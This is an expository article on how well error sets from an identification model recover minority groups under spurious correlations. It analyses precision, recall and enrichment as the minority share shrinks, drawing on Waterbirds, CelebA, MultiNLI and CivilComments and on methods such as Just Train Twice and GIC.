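# How well misclassified training examples recover minority groups as a spurious correlation nears completeness

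## Error sets, shortcuts and the measures of detection

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has no part in the task. Software that sorts photographs of birds may pick up that gulls nearly always have sea behind them, and then sort by the sea. The background here is a shortcut, since it predicts the label without defining it, and the bird itself is the core feature. Majority examples are the training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In minority examples it contradicts the label. (Many papers write "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" instead.)

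If the background of every photograph were recorded, the problem would be easy to fix by giving the minority examples more weight. Backgrounds usually aren't recorded, so several methods train a first model, the identification model, and use the training examples it misclassifies, the error set, as a stand-in for the minority. The quality of this stand-in depends on how much of the minority the error set contains and how many other examples it includes.

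### Standard training on Waterbirds

Much of this research uses one dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds from photographs onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The training set has 4,795 images in four groups. The last column below gives the test accuracies that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured in *Just Train Twice* (2021) for a model trained the standard way.

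| Group | Training images | Share | Does the background agree with the label? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | yes | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | no | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | no | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | yes | 96.3% |

The two mismatched groups together have 240 images, so the minority share, π, is 5%. At π = 0 the correlation is complete.

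Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The loss ℓ is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Every image counts equally, which is a problem because a rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) right. Learning to tell a gull from a finch can correct only the remaining 240.

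The shortcut must be easier to learn than the intended feature for the failure to occur, so rarity alone does not explain it. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* with images of handwritten digits in which each digit almost always had its own colour. On test images where digit and colour were unrelated, the correlation hurt only the network trained to name the digit. That network scored 50.34%, against 96.41% for one trained on data without the correlation, while a network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%. During training, the loss on the majority dropped quickly to nearly zero, while the loss on the minority first rose and fell only after the network had learned the majority.

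A large network trained for long enough also fits the training examples that go against the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, the combination of label and background with the lowest accuracy. Such a model still misclassifies many new waterbirds in forests, but it leaves no training mistakes to collect. When the researchers instead used a strong penalty on large weights, training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7%, and when they stopped training early, it was 7.1%.

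### Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes use of that early phase. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the training set for T steps, then stop.
2. Run this model over the same training set and put every example that it misclassifies into the error set E.
3. Build an enlarged training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
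4. Train a second model on the enlarged set in the ordinary way, and keep only this one.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to minimising λ · Σ ℓ over the examples in E, plus Σ ℓ over all the others. With λ = 1 this is standard training. Both T and the upweighting factor λ need tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned them for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups, so the method still needs some group labels, though not on the training data. They chose T = 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 for a far larger set of celebrity faces.

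Learning from Failure, published a year earlier by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side on the same batches and deliberately biases the first. The first network's loss is the generalised cross entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label and q = 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The network therefore keeps learning mainly from the examples it fits early and learns less from the rest.

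The second network trains with the ordinary loss, but each example carries a weight:

W(x) = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

Here CE_B and CE_D are the ordinary cross-entropy losses, −log p, of the biased and the second network on that example. In practice, Nam and colleagues smooth both with a moving average. If the biased network gives a gull at sea a probability of 0.99 for "waterbird" and the second network gives it 0.70, the weight is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.36), or about 0.03. If the two networks give a gull in a forest probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30, the weight is 3.00/(3.00 + 1.20), or 0.71.

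The deliberate bias in the first network matters a good deal to Learning from Failure. When the first network also used the ordinary loss, the second network reached 49.9% on coloured digits at a minority share of 1%, no better than the 50.3% of standard training. With the generalised loss it reached 74.0%. Just Train Twice can use an ordinary network for the same job because it stops that network early. It also divides the training examples only once, into mistakes and everything else, whereas Learning from Failure has no error set and uses weights between 0 and 1 that change throughout training.

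### Scoring an error set

Take an invented training set of 1,000 examples with 50 in the minority, and an identification model that makes 100 mistakes:

| | In the error set | Not in the error set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority examples | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Majority examples | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a training set has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and the error set contains 60 of the majority and 40 of the minority. Precision is the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group sought, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall, r, is the fraction of that group that is in the error set, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-flag rate, f, is the fraction of majority examples in the error set, 60 of 950, or 6.3%. Enrichment is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. For the minority, this is 40% over 5%, or 8. Dividing recall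 by the fraction of all examples in the error set gives the same number (80% over 10%).

When λ is large, the second model trains almost entirely on the error set, so the minority share of its training data is close to the error set's precision. With λ = 100, the enlarged set has 100 × 100 + 900 = 10,900 entries, of which 40 × 100 + 10 = 4,010 (36.8%) come from the minority, compared with a precision of 40%.

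### "Minority" and "worst group" give different scores

All of these scores depend on the choice of target group, which differs between papers. Some count the whole minority, while Liu and colleagues report precision and recall for the worst group only.

A detector described by Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, shows how far apart the two can be. It does not use an error set. It takes a fully trained model, blurs every Waterbirds training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. This is a single run on a single dataset, but Kumar gives the flagged share of each group, so one can score the same 462 flagged images in three ways:

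| Group sought | Size | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minority | 240 | 169 | 36.6% | 70.4% | 7.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 39 | 8.4% | 69.6% | 7.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 130 | 28.1% | 70.7% | 7.3 |

Recall and enrichment hardly change. Precision falls by more than three quarters between the first row and the second, although the detector is the same, because 130 correctly detected landbirds on water count as errors in the second row. Even a perfect detector that flagged only the 240 minority images would have a worst-group precision of just 56/240, or 23.3%. A low worst-group precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the worst group.

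A small difference in accuracy can also decide which group counts as the worst. In Kumar's run, waterbirds on land are clearly last, at 57.3% against 77.8% for landbirds on water. In the baseline of Liu and colleagues, the figures are 72.6% and 73.3%. If landbirds on water had scored lower there, the "worst group" would have been more than three times as large and its precision would have changed accordingly.

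### Precision among the k highest scores

Loss, or a weight like W, gives each example a score but doesn't classify it as minority or majority. To evaluate such scores, researchers often rank the examples and look only at the top k, where k is the true size of the minority. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares several detectors this way. Precision and recall are then always equal, because both divide the number of minority examples in the top k by k. If 35 of the top 50 examples belong to a minority of 50, both are 35/50.

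This makes detectors easy to compare, but it requires a number that nobody has in practice. In their own method, Jung and colleagues instead take the 100 highest-scored examples of each class from each of three separate runs and keep those that appear in all three sets.

Top-k precision is also not directly comparable with the precision of an error set, because k is chosen and the size of an error set is not. In the invented example, the minority has 50 members and the error set has 100, so the error set's precision could not exceed 50% even with perfect recall. In a two-class task, the misclassified examples are exactly the ones with the highest loss, so that error set is the top 100 of a ranking by loss. The top 50 of the same ranking might contain anywhere from 0 to 40 minority examples, which would give a top-50 precision between 0 and 80%.

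Jung and colleagues stress precision, arguing that wrongly upweighted majority examples can strengthen the shortcut. Kumar holds that recall matters more, since upweighting a majority image does less harm than missing a minority one.

### The other test sets

- CelebA: 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or not blond and the shortcut is gender.
- MultiNLI: 206,175 pairs of sentences. The label is whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second.
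- CivilComments: online comments. The label is toxic or not toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion.
- Colored MNIST: the handwritten digits mentioned above, each digit paired with a colour. Researchers set the minority share themselves, usually to 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10: small pictures of ten kinds of object, each kind paired with one sort of image damage such as blur or frost, at the same four shares.
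- BFFHQ: photographs of faces. The label is young or old and the shortcut is gender. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, use 19,104 majority images and 96 minority images, a share of 0.5%.

The stated minority shares are not always exact. Lee and colleagues' "5%" version of Colored MNIST has 2,449 minority images out of 55,000 (4.5%), and their other three versions fall short by about the same proportion. Their Corrupted CIFAR-10 shares are accurate.

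Papers define the minority groups in CelebA differently. Liu and colleagues count blond men and non-blond women, since both go against the link between women and blond hair. But non-blond women, at 71,629 images, are the largest group in the training set, and the two groups together make up 45% of it. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) instead counts the smaller group within each label, which makes the 66,874 non-blond men a minority. Blond men, with 1,387 images (0.9% of the training set), are a minority under both definitions and are also the worst group.

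Liu and colleagues do not attempt the split for MultiNLI and CivilComments, because MultiNLI has three labels and several identities can appear in the same CivilComments comment. Only the scores for individual groups exist for these two datasets.

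## What the arithmetic of rare groups predicts

Recall (r) and the false-flag rate (f) are the identification model's error rates on the minority and the majority. Precision, unlike r and f, depends on group size. As the minority shrinks, minority examples can therefore make up a much smaller share of the error set even if r and f stay the same.

### Precision as the minority shrinks

Take a training set of n examples with a minority share of π. It has πn minority examples, and the identification model gets πrn of them wrong. The majority has (1 − π)n examples and contributes (1 − π)fn mistakes. Precision is the minority's mistakes divided by all mistakes, and n cancels:

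precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which also explains why most positive results in screening for a rare disease are false alarms. The table below uses invented rates, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and a training set of 100,000 examples.

| Minority share | Minority examples in the error set | Majority examples in the error set | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% | 9.7 |
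| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 15.4 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% | 16.6 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 17.7 |

Nearly the whole training set is majority in every row, so the number of majority mistakes hardly changes while the number of minority mistakes shrinks. Once πr is small compared with f, the denominator is roughly f and precision is roughly πr/f, which here is 18π. At π = 0.1% this approximation gives 1.8%, which matches the exact formula. At 1% it gives 18% instead of 15.4%, and at 5% it gives 90%, which is far too high. Where the approximation holds, precision falls in proportion to the minority's share of the training set.

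In the last row, λ = 100 would raise the minority's share of the second model's training data from 0.1% to 1.5%, and a larger λ could not raise it above the precision of 1.8%.

The formula is easier to read as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × r/f

So r and f affect precision only through their ratio. A model with r = 0.09 and f = 0.005 would have the same precisions as in the table but would find a tenth as many minority examples.

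### Why enrichment levels off

Dividing precision by π gives the enrichment:

enrichment = r / (πr + (1 − π)f)

As π approaches zero, enrichment approaches r/f, or 18 with the rates above. From the top of the table to the bottom, enrichment nearly doubles while precision drops from 49% to under 2%. As the correlation nears completeness, majority examples make up more and more of the error set, but a paper that reported only enrichment would make the detector seem to improve.

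An error set that contains only minority examples has the highest possible enrichment, 1/π, which is 20 at π = 5% and 1,000 at π = 0.1%. An enrichment of 17.7 would therefore be excellent for the larger minority and very poor for the smaller one. Readers who know the group's share can multiply it by the enrichment to get precision. Liu and colleagues report both enrichment and precision, and for MultiNLI the worst group has an enrichment of 2.2 but makes up only 2.2% of the error set.

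The ratio r/f is also unstable when both rates are small. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) shows that the ratio of two groups' error rates, used as a measure of demographic bias, has no limit as both rates go to zero, because its value depends on how they approach zero. An identification model that trains for too long ends up with error rates this small. Suppose it misclassifies 2 of the 240 minority images in Waterbirds and 5 of the 4,555 majority images. Then r/f is 7.6, and one more minority mistake raises it to 11.4.

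### The false-flag rate that a rare minority requires

Half of the error set belongs to the minority when πr = (1 − π)f, which means

f = πr / (1 − π)

With r = 0.9, an error set that is half minority requires f to be 4.7% at π = 5%, 0.91% at π = 1% and 0.09% at π = 0.1%. The table's f of 5% is slightly too high at π = 5% and about 55 times too high at π = 0.1%. For an error set that is 80% minority, f has to be a quarter of these values.

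Better recall barely helps, because raising r from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 allows f to be only 11% higher. Holding precision steady while the minority shrinks tenfold therefore requires reducing f about tenfold.

At π = 0.1%, the identification model would have to be right on 99.91% of the majority and wrong on 90% of the minority. A model could do that only if the shortcut were clearly visible in nearly every majority example and the model had learned almost nothing else. In a collection of bird photographs, ambiguous backgrounds in a few percent of the images would be enough to rule this out.

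### Training sets with one minority example or none

With very small shares, chance matters as well. In a training set the size of Waterbirds (4,795 images) with π = 0.02%, the expected number of minority examples is 0.96. If each example is an independent draw, the probability of getting none at all is 0.9998^4795, or 38%. The probability of exactly one is 37%, which leaves 25% for two or more. (Benchmarks in which the researchers place a fixed number of minority examples avoid this kind of chance, but data that someone has simply collected do not.)

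At r = 0.9, 42% of such training sets would produce an error set with no minority examples. At f = 0.05, every error set would contain about 240 majority examples.

Measured recall also becomes coarse, because with five minority examples, roughly the number expected at π = 0.1% in a training set of this size, it can only be a multiple of 20%. A model with a true r of 0.9 would find all five about 59% of the time and four of them about 33% of the time. If one detector scores 80% and another 100% in a single run, that is little evidence that they differ.

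At π = 0 there are no minority examples, so recall and enrichment are both zero divided by zero, although enrichment approaches 18 as π approaches zero. Precision is zero because the error set contains only the fraction f of the majority that the identification model still misclassifies. Just Train Twice would upweight those 240 or so images as usual.

Without group labels, one cannot tell whether the error set contains any minority examples. The only observable rate is the overall training error, πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the minority's share of the training set and r and f are the error rates on the minority and majority. With π = 1%, r = 0.9 and f = 5%, the training error is 5.85% and the error set's precision is 15%. With no minority at all and f = 5.85%, the training error is the same but the precision is zero.

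Low overall error also doesn't show whether the misclassified examples are the minority group. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, point out that a classifier with 1% test error might misclassify every member of some minority group. If the same happened on training data with π = 1%, the error set would be exactly the minority group. But a 1% training error could equally come entirely from blurry majority photographs.

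### Whether r and f stay fixed

The weakest assumption here is that r and f are constant. Each minority share requires a new training set and a new identification model, and there are reasons to expect both rates to change.

Recall might rise because fewer examples contradict the shortcut, so together they push the model away from it less during training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this argument that does not depend on the type of network. The training loss is L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. Training tends to settle at critical points, where the gradient is zero. Let τ be an upper bound on the gradient and curvature of L₀, and let δ be a lower bound on the curvature of L₁ near its own critical points. If τ is small enough, every critical point of L lies within 4τ/δ of exactly one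 critical point of L₁. Since L₀ is a sum over the minority examples divided by n, τ shrinks along with π, and the model trained on all the data approaches one trained on the majority alone.

They also measured how long training takes to get from one to the other. In an image task with a minority of about 3%, they trained a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on only the majority, then on all the data. The weights had to move by just 0.6% of their length, but this took an average of 469 epochs over 30 runs. An identification model that stops early may well never get that far.

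If this is right, r and f should approach the error rates of a model trained only on majority examples as π goes to zero. The limit for r need not be close to 1. A model trained on gulls at sea and finches in woodland may learn something about the birds as well as the backgrounds, and it would then classify some gulls in woodland correctly.

A less directly relevant theoretical result comes from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who study linear classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. When the data are Gaussian, the most extreme examples of a large group lie further out than those of a small group, which shifts the boundary in a way that harms the small group. For unequal classes, they prove that the harm grows as the minority shrinks relative to the majority, and they obtain similar results for unequal groups within classes. The effect disappears with uniformly distributed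 data, which have no tails. Their classifiers make no training mistakes, so the result concerns errors on new examples and would apply to r only if the error set came from held-out data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, find that the direction can vary. In their model, a small network learns from several Gaussian groups. Learning gets worse when the group with the least spread-out features becomes rarer, and also when the group with the most spread-out features becomes more common. Their model has no shortcut, since the same rule assigns labels in every group. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that r rises steadily, but little more.

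The false-flag rate could rise or fall. With fewer counterexamples, the shortcut predicts the training labels better, so the model may fit the majority faster and misclassify less of it by the time training stops. But a model that relies more on the background does worse on majority examples whose background is faint or partly hidden, which a model that also used the bird would have classified correctly. There may be more of these hard examples as the correlation tightens.

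Some mistakes probably don't depend on π. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) warns that an error set may include examples that no model could learn, such as annotation errors. If these make up 1% of the majority and the identification model hasn't memorised them, f cannot fall below 1%. Precision at π = 0.1% is then at most about 9%, even with perfect recall.

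The theory of early training has a similar gap. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer network's output separates majority from minority groups early on, by a margin that grows with the difference in their sizes. With two equally large classes, this difference is (1 − 2π)/2 of the training set, so it only increases from 0.45 at π = 5% to 0.499 at π = 0.1%. The guarantee also excludes a small fraction of each group, which does not shrink with π. When the minority is rare enough, the excluded majority examples could outnumber it.

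### When high loss indicates a minority example

An error set includes every misclassified example, whatever its loss. Keeping only the examples with the highest loss might work better, since it lowers f, though it also lowers r. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) relies on this idea and claims that a misclassified example with very high loss "probably belongs to the minority group". Whether that is true depends on the shapes of the two groups' loss distributions.

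Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) work out the conditions in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. Their method, EVaLS, selects the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss held-out examples in each class and retrains only the last layer of a trained model on them. The low-loss examples are supposed to represent the majority group and the high-loss examples the minority, so that the two groups are about equal in size.

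The analysis considers one class at a time and uses the logit, the model's raw score before it is turned into a probability. Within a class, a low logit for the correct label means a high loss. Ghaznavi and colleagues assume that the logits follow two bell curves, one for the minority with mean μ_min and standard deviation σ_min, and one for the majority with μ_maj and σ_maj. The minority makes up a share ε of the class, at most one half. They ask whether there are two cut-offs such that the examples below the lower one and above the upper one, taken together, are half minority and half majority.

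Such cut-offs always exist if σ_min is at least as large as σ_maj. If it is smaller, two conditions have to hold. One is a minimum share for the minority:

ε ≥ sigmoid( −(μ_maj − μ_min)² / (2(σ_maj² − σ_min²)) − log(σ_maj/σ_min) )

Here sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The other condition is that more minority than majority examples lie below the best lower cut-off. Ghaznavi and colleagues note that the minority therefore cannot be too small a share of the data, but that it can be smaller when the means are further apart. For example, if the standard deviations are 6 for the majority and 5 for the minority, the minority share must be at least 0.9% when the means are 10 apart and at least 21% when they are 5 apart.

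The spread matters because the wider of two bell curves always dominates far enough into the tail, however few examples it represents. If the minority's curve is wider, or equally wide with a lower mean, the highest-loss examples come mostly from the minority. If the majority's curve is wider, they come mostly from the majority, and a stricter loss cutoff eventually lowers precision.

Ghaznavi and colleagues measured the spreads on trained models. The minority group's spread was larger than the majority's in both Waterbirds classes (6.31 against 6.23, and 6.97 against 4.75) and among blond people in CelebA (7.64 against 6.48). By their criterion, balanced cut-offs should exist for these datasets at any minority share.

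That they exist does not mean that they leave anything to train on. Balance is possible only if more than half of the examples below the lower cut-off are minority examples. For the blond class in CelebA, the mean logit is −1.02 for men and 6.42 for women. Putting these means and the standard deviations above into the two bell curves gives the highest lower cut-off that meets this requirement, and the number of men below it in a class of 10,000:

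| Men's share of the class | Men | Lower cut-off | Men below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (about the real share) | 600 | −8.6 | 96 |
| 1% | 100 | −16.3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | −24 | 0.01 |

At a share of 1%, a balanced selection would depend on two men, and at 0.1% there would almost never be one to select. The calculation relies on the far tails of the bell curves, where real logits may not follow them, and it assumes fixed means and spreads. Ghaznavi and colleagues expect the gap between the means to widen as a model relies more on the shortcut, which would improve these numbers. They choose k by trying several values on validation data rather than deriving the cut-offs. They list small datasets as a limitation of the method because too few examples remain for retraining.

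The two bell curves also assume a single shortcut that splits each class in two. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) drops that assumption for a related method, which uses a biased model to divide the training set into an inferred majority and minority but does not select by loss. The paper gives two criteria that the division must meet for later training to remove the shortcut. The division meets both on digits with two colours, but it can fail them on real datasets and, in theory, when there are several kinds of shortcut. The best classifier under the training objective then still depends on a shortcut.

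## What published error sets contain

The values of r and f in the tables above were invented. Measured values come mainly from Liu and colleagues, who used the group labels of their training data to check the error sets that Just Train Twice produced. They tuned with group labels, so these error sets are probably better than an untuned model's. For each dataset, they report the error set's recall and precision for the worst group, and that group's share of the training data (the base rate).

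| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Base rate | Enrichment | Size of error set (share of training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 | about 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 | about 31% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 | about 11% |

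The last column is a calculation that does not appear in the audit. Recall times base rate is the fraction of the training set that is in both the worst group and the error set. Dividing it by precision gives the size of the whole error set as a fraction of the training set. For MultiNLI this is 0.671 × 0.010 / 0.022, or 0.305.

Enrichment, which is recall divided by the error set's share of the training data, varies widely between the datasets, mostly because the size of the error set does. That size differs by a factor of about 6, and recall by a factor of only 1.4. On MultiNLI the identification model misclassifies nearly a third of the training data. A random third would contain about a third of the worst group, so a recall of 67.1% is only about twice as good as chance.

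### The Waterbirds error set, rebuilt

The other 81% of the Waterbirds error set includes landbirds on water as well as majority images. The number of each can be calculated from the group sizes and the enrichment of each group, which Liu and colleagues also publish. A recall of 87.5% is 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If these 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, the set has about 257 images. Each group's share of the set is its enrichment times its share of the training data.

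| Group | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the error set | Fraction of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 15.92 | 49 of 56 | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 6.97 | 68 of 184 | 26.5% | 37.0% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 2.40 | 136 of 1,057 | 52.9% | 12.9% |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 0.02 | 4 of 3,498 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Only the enrichments are published. The counts are a reconstruction, and they reproduce all four enrichments if one divides by base rates rounded to one decimal, which the original calculation seems to have used (19.1 / 1.2 is 15.92).

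Over both minority groups, recall is 117 of 240, or 49%, and precision is 117 of 257, or 46%. The largest group in the error set is one in which the background agrees with the label. The false-flag rate is 140 of 4,555 majority images, or 3.1%. Recall is far below the invented r = 0.9, and the false-flag rate is somewhat below the invented f = 0.05. The ratio r/f is 15.9, close to the invented 18, so the precision table in the previous section is roughly right for this detector if its rates stay fixed.

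### Rare classes

Liu and colleagues suggest that the error set contains so many waterbirds on water because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. The rebuilt set allows a partial check of this because the minority share is 5% within each class, so the classes differ in size but not in how strongly the background predicts the label.

| | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the class | 3,682 | 1,113 |
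| Minority share within the class | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Recall | 37% | 87.5% |
| False-flag rate | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| Precision | 94% | 26% |
| Precision at a minority share of 0.5%, if the rates stayed the same | 62% | 3% |

Among landbirds the error set is almost pure, but it misses most of the minority. Among waterbirds it finds nearly all of the minority, and three quarters of what it contains is majority. (The figures for landbirds rest on four false flags, so the 62% in particular could easily be well off.)

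A bias towards the more common class would produce both patterns. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an image shows a landbird are the odds suggested by its contents multiplied by the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds, 3,682/1,113, or 3.3. Suppose an image shows a lake with many trees around it, so the background gives the identification model only weak evidence. The factor of 3.3 then makes the model predict "landbird". This is wrong if the bird is a duck, so a majority image enters the error set, but right if the bird is a finch, so a minority image stays out.

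CelebA has a larger imbalance, with 5.7 non-blond people for each blond person, and the effect is also larger. The error set has about 14,000 images, which divide as follows.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Share of the error set | Fraction of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 10.44 | 9% | 95% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 5.42 | 76% | 47% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 0.32 | 13% | 3% |
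| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 0.01 | under 1% | 0.1% |

Three quarters of the error set are blond women, who fit the spurious correlation between gender and hair colour. After one epoch of training, the identification model misclassifies about half of all blond people in the training set, including nearly all of the men and nearly half of the women.

The published table may have the two non-blond rows swapped. Enrichment generally falls as accuracy rises, but non-blond men have both higher test accuracy than non-blond women (99.3% against 95.1%) and higher enrichment. The four shares add up to 99.4% as printed and 100.3% with the two enrichments swapped, which is slightly closer to 100%. Either way, non-blond people make up only about 14% of the error set.

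CivilComments is the clearest case. Comments that mention an identity are more often toxic, so the minority consists of harmless comments that mention one. In the audit, the enrichment of toxic comments is between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight identities, and that of non-toxic comments is between 0.03 and 0.09. Multiplied by the size of the error set, these figures imply that it contains about 95% of the toxic comments and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones. The identification model evidently predicted "not toxic" for almost every comment that mentioned an identity, so its mistakes are nearly all toxic comments.

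The 96.9% recall on CivilComments is therefore recall of a rare class. In the worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians, the shortcut predicts the correct label. The error set contains almost none of the harmless comments that the shortcut would lead a model to misclassify. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on this dataset as a method that uses the group of every training example.

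Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. False flags from a rare class are therefore not necessarily harmful, though they don't help find minority groups.

### Hard examples in a balanced dataset

Class rarity cannot explain the MultiNLI error set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that, of the four benchmarks, only MultiNLI has balanced classes from the start. Yet its error set is the largest and least pure of the four. Multiplying each group's enrichment by the size of the error set gives the fraction of the group that the identification model got wrong:

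| Label | With a negation word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67% | 33% |
| Entailment | 35% | 22% |
| Contradiction | 6% | 41% |

The first column shows the shortcut. The model has learned that a negation word such as "never" indicates a contradiction, and it correctly classifies 94% of the contradictions that contain one. A negation word doubles the error rate on neutral pairs and raises it by more than half on entailments.

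The pairs in the second column contain no negation word, so they neither follow the shortcut nor contradict it the way a gull in a forest does. The model has to compare what the two sentences mean, and it misclassifies 22% to 41% of these pairs. They make up most of the error set because they are much more common than pairs with a negation word.

Part of the problem is probably that the identification model is weak. The best setting Liu and colleagues found trained it for two epochs with a plain optimiser, while the second model used a more elaborate one. On MultiNLI, ordinary training misclassified about 18% of test pairs (82.4% average accuracy), whereas the identification model misclassified 31% of the pairs it had trained on. A stronger identification model would make fewer mistakes on ordinary pairs, but it might also fit more of the worst group.

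### Examples with the highest loss

An older approach, conditional value at risk (CVaR), also concentrates on difficult examples. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss, and recomputes this set as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues tuned α for worst-group accuracy and recorded how much of the worst group the high-loss set contained during training.

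- On Waterbirds (α = 0.2), the contents swung widely. At some points the set held as little as 20% of the worst group, against nearly 90% for the error set. The authors put the worst group's share of the set at 1% to 10%. A fifth of the training data is 959 images, though, and all 56 waterbirds on land would be only 5.8% of that, so the upper figure cannot refer to a set of this size.
- On CelebA (α = 0.00852), recall was 13%, against nearly 95% for the error set. Here α is exactly the share of blond men, so the set has as many members as the group and precision must also be 13%. This is a little better than the 9.4% of the error set, which is ten times as large.
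- On MultiNLI (α = 0.5), the set covers half of the training data, so its enrichment could not exceed 2. The worst group's share of it fell steadily during training.

In a two-class task, high loss and misclassification pick out the same kind of example, so neither is the better signal. The important difference between CVaR and Just Train Twice is which model selects the examples. CVaR trains a model on the examples where that model's own loss is highest, so as the model learns them, their loss drops and other examples replace them. Just Train Twice takes its list of misclassified examples from a separate model that it then discards, so the list stays fixed.

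Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by redrawing Just Train Twice's error set from the second model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they redrew the set every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20, 86.8% every 30 and 88.6% every 50. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the interval, but the results are consistent with the swings in the high-loss set.

### Inferring the shortcut with a second dataset

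Creager and colleagues published another alternative, an environment inference method called EIIL, in 2021. It searches for the division of the training data into groups that makes a biased model look worst, then trains a second model to do well on each group. Like the error set, it works from the mistakes of an ordinary model.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) proposes GIC, a method that needs a second dataset for comparison, in which the groups occur in different proportions from the training data. The reasoning is that a shortcut's link to the label changes between datasets, while the core feature's link does not. For example, 85% of the images with a water background in the Waterbirds training set show waterbirds, compared with 22% in the validation set, where each class is split evenly between the backgrounds.

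GIC takes the image features of a trained network and fits a one-layer classifier on them. The classifier's output ŝ is a guess at the shortcut. With labelled comparison data, training minimises

H(y, ŝ) − γ · KL( P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comp(y | ŝ) )

H is the cross-entropy between the label y and the guess, so the first term rewards guesses that predict the label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The second term rewards guesses whose link to the label differs between the two datasets. A classifier that relies on the background does well on both terms, while one that relies on the bird does well only on the first. The weight γ is 10 on most datasets. For comparison data without labels, Han and Zou replace y in the second term with the image features. The inferred minority is the set of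 examples whose guess and label disagree.

Han and Zou measure recovery of the whole minority rather than the worst group. They report recall above 60% on all four datasets and above 80% on all but Waterbirds. Their method's recall was well above that of an ordinary model and EIIL, and its precision was higher on almost every dataset. One dataset, a two-class version of the coloured digits, has a 20% minority share, which makes high precision much easier to achieve.

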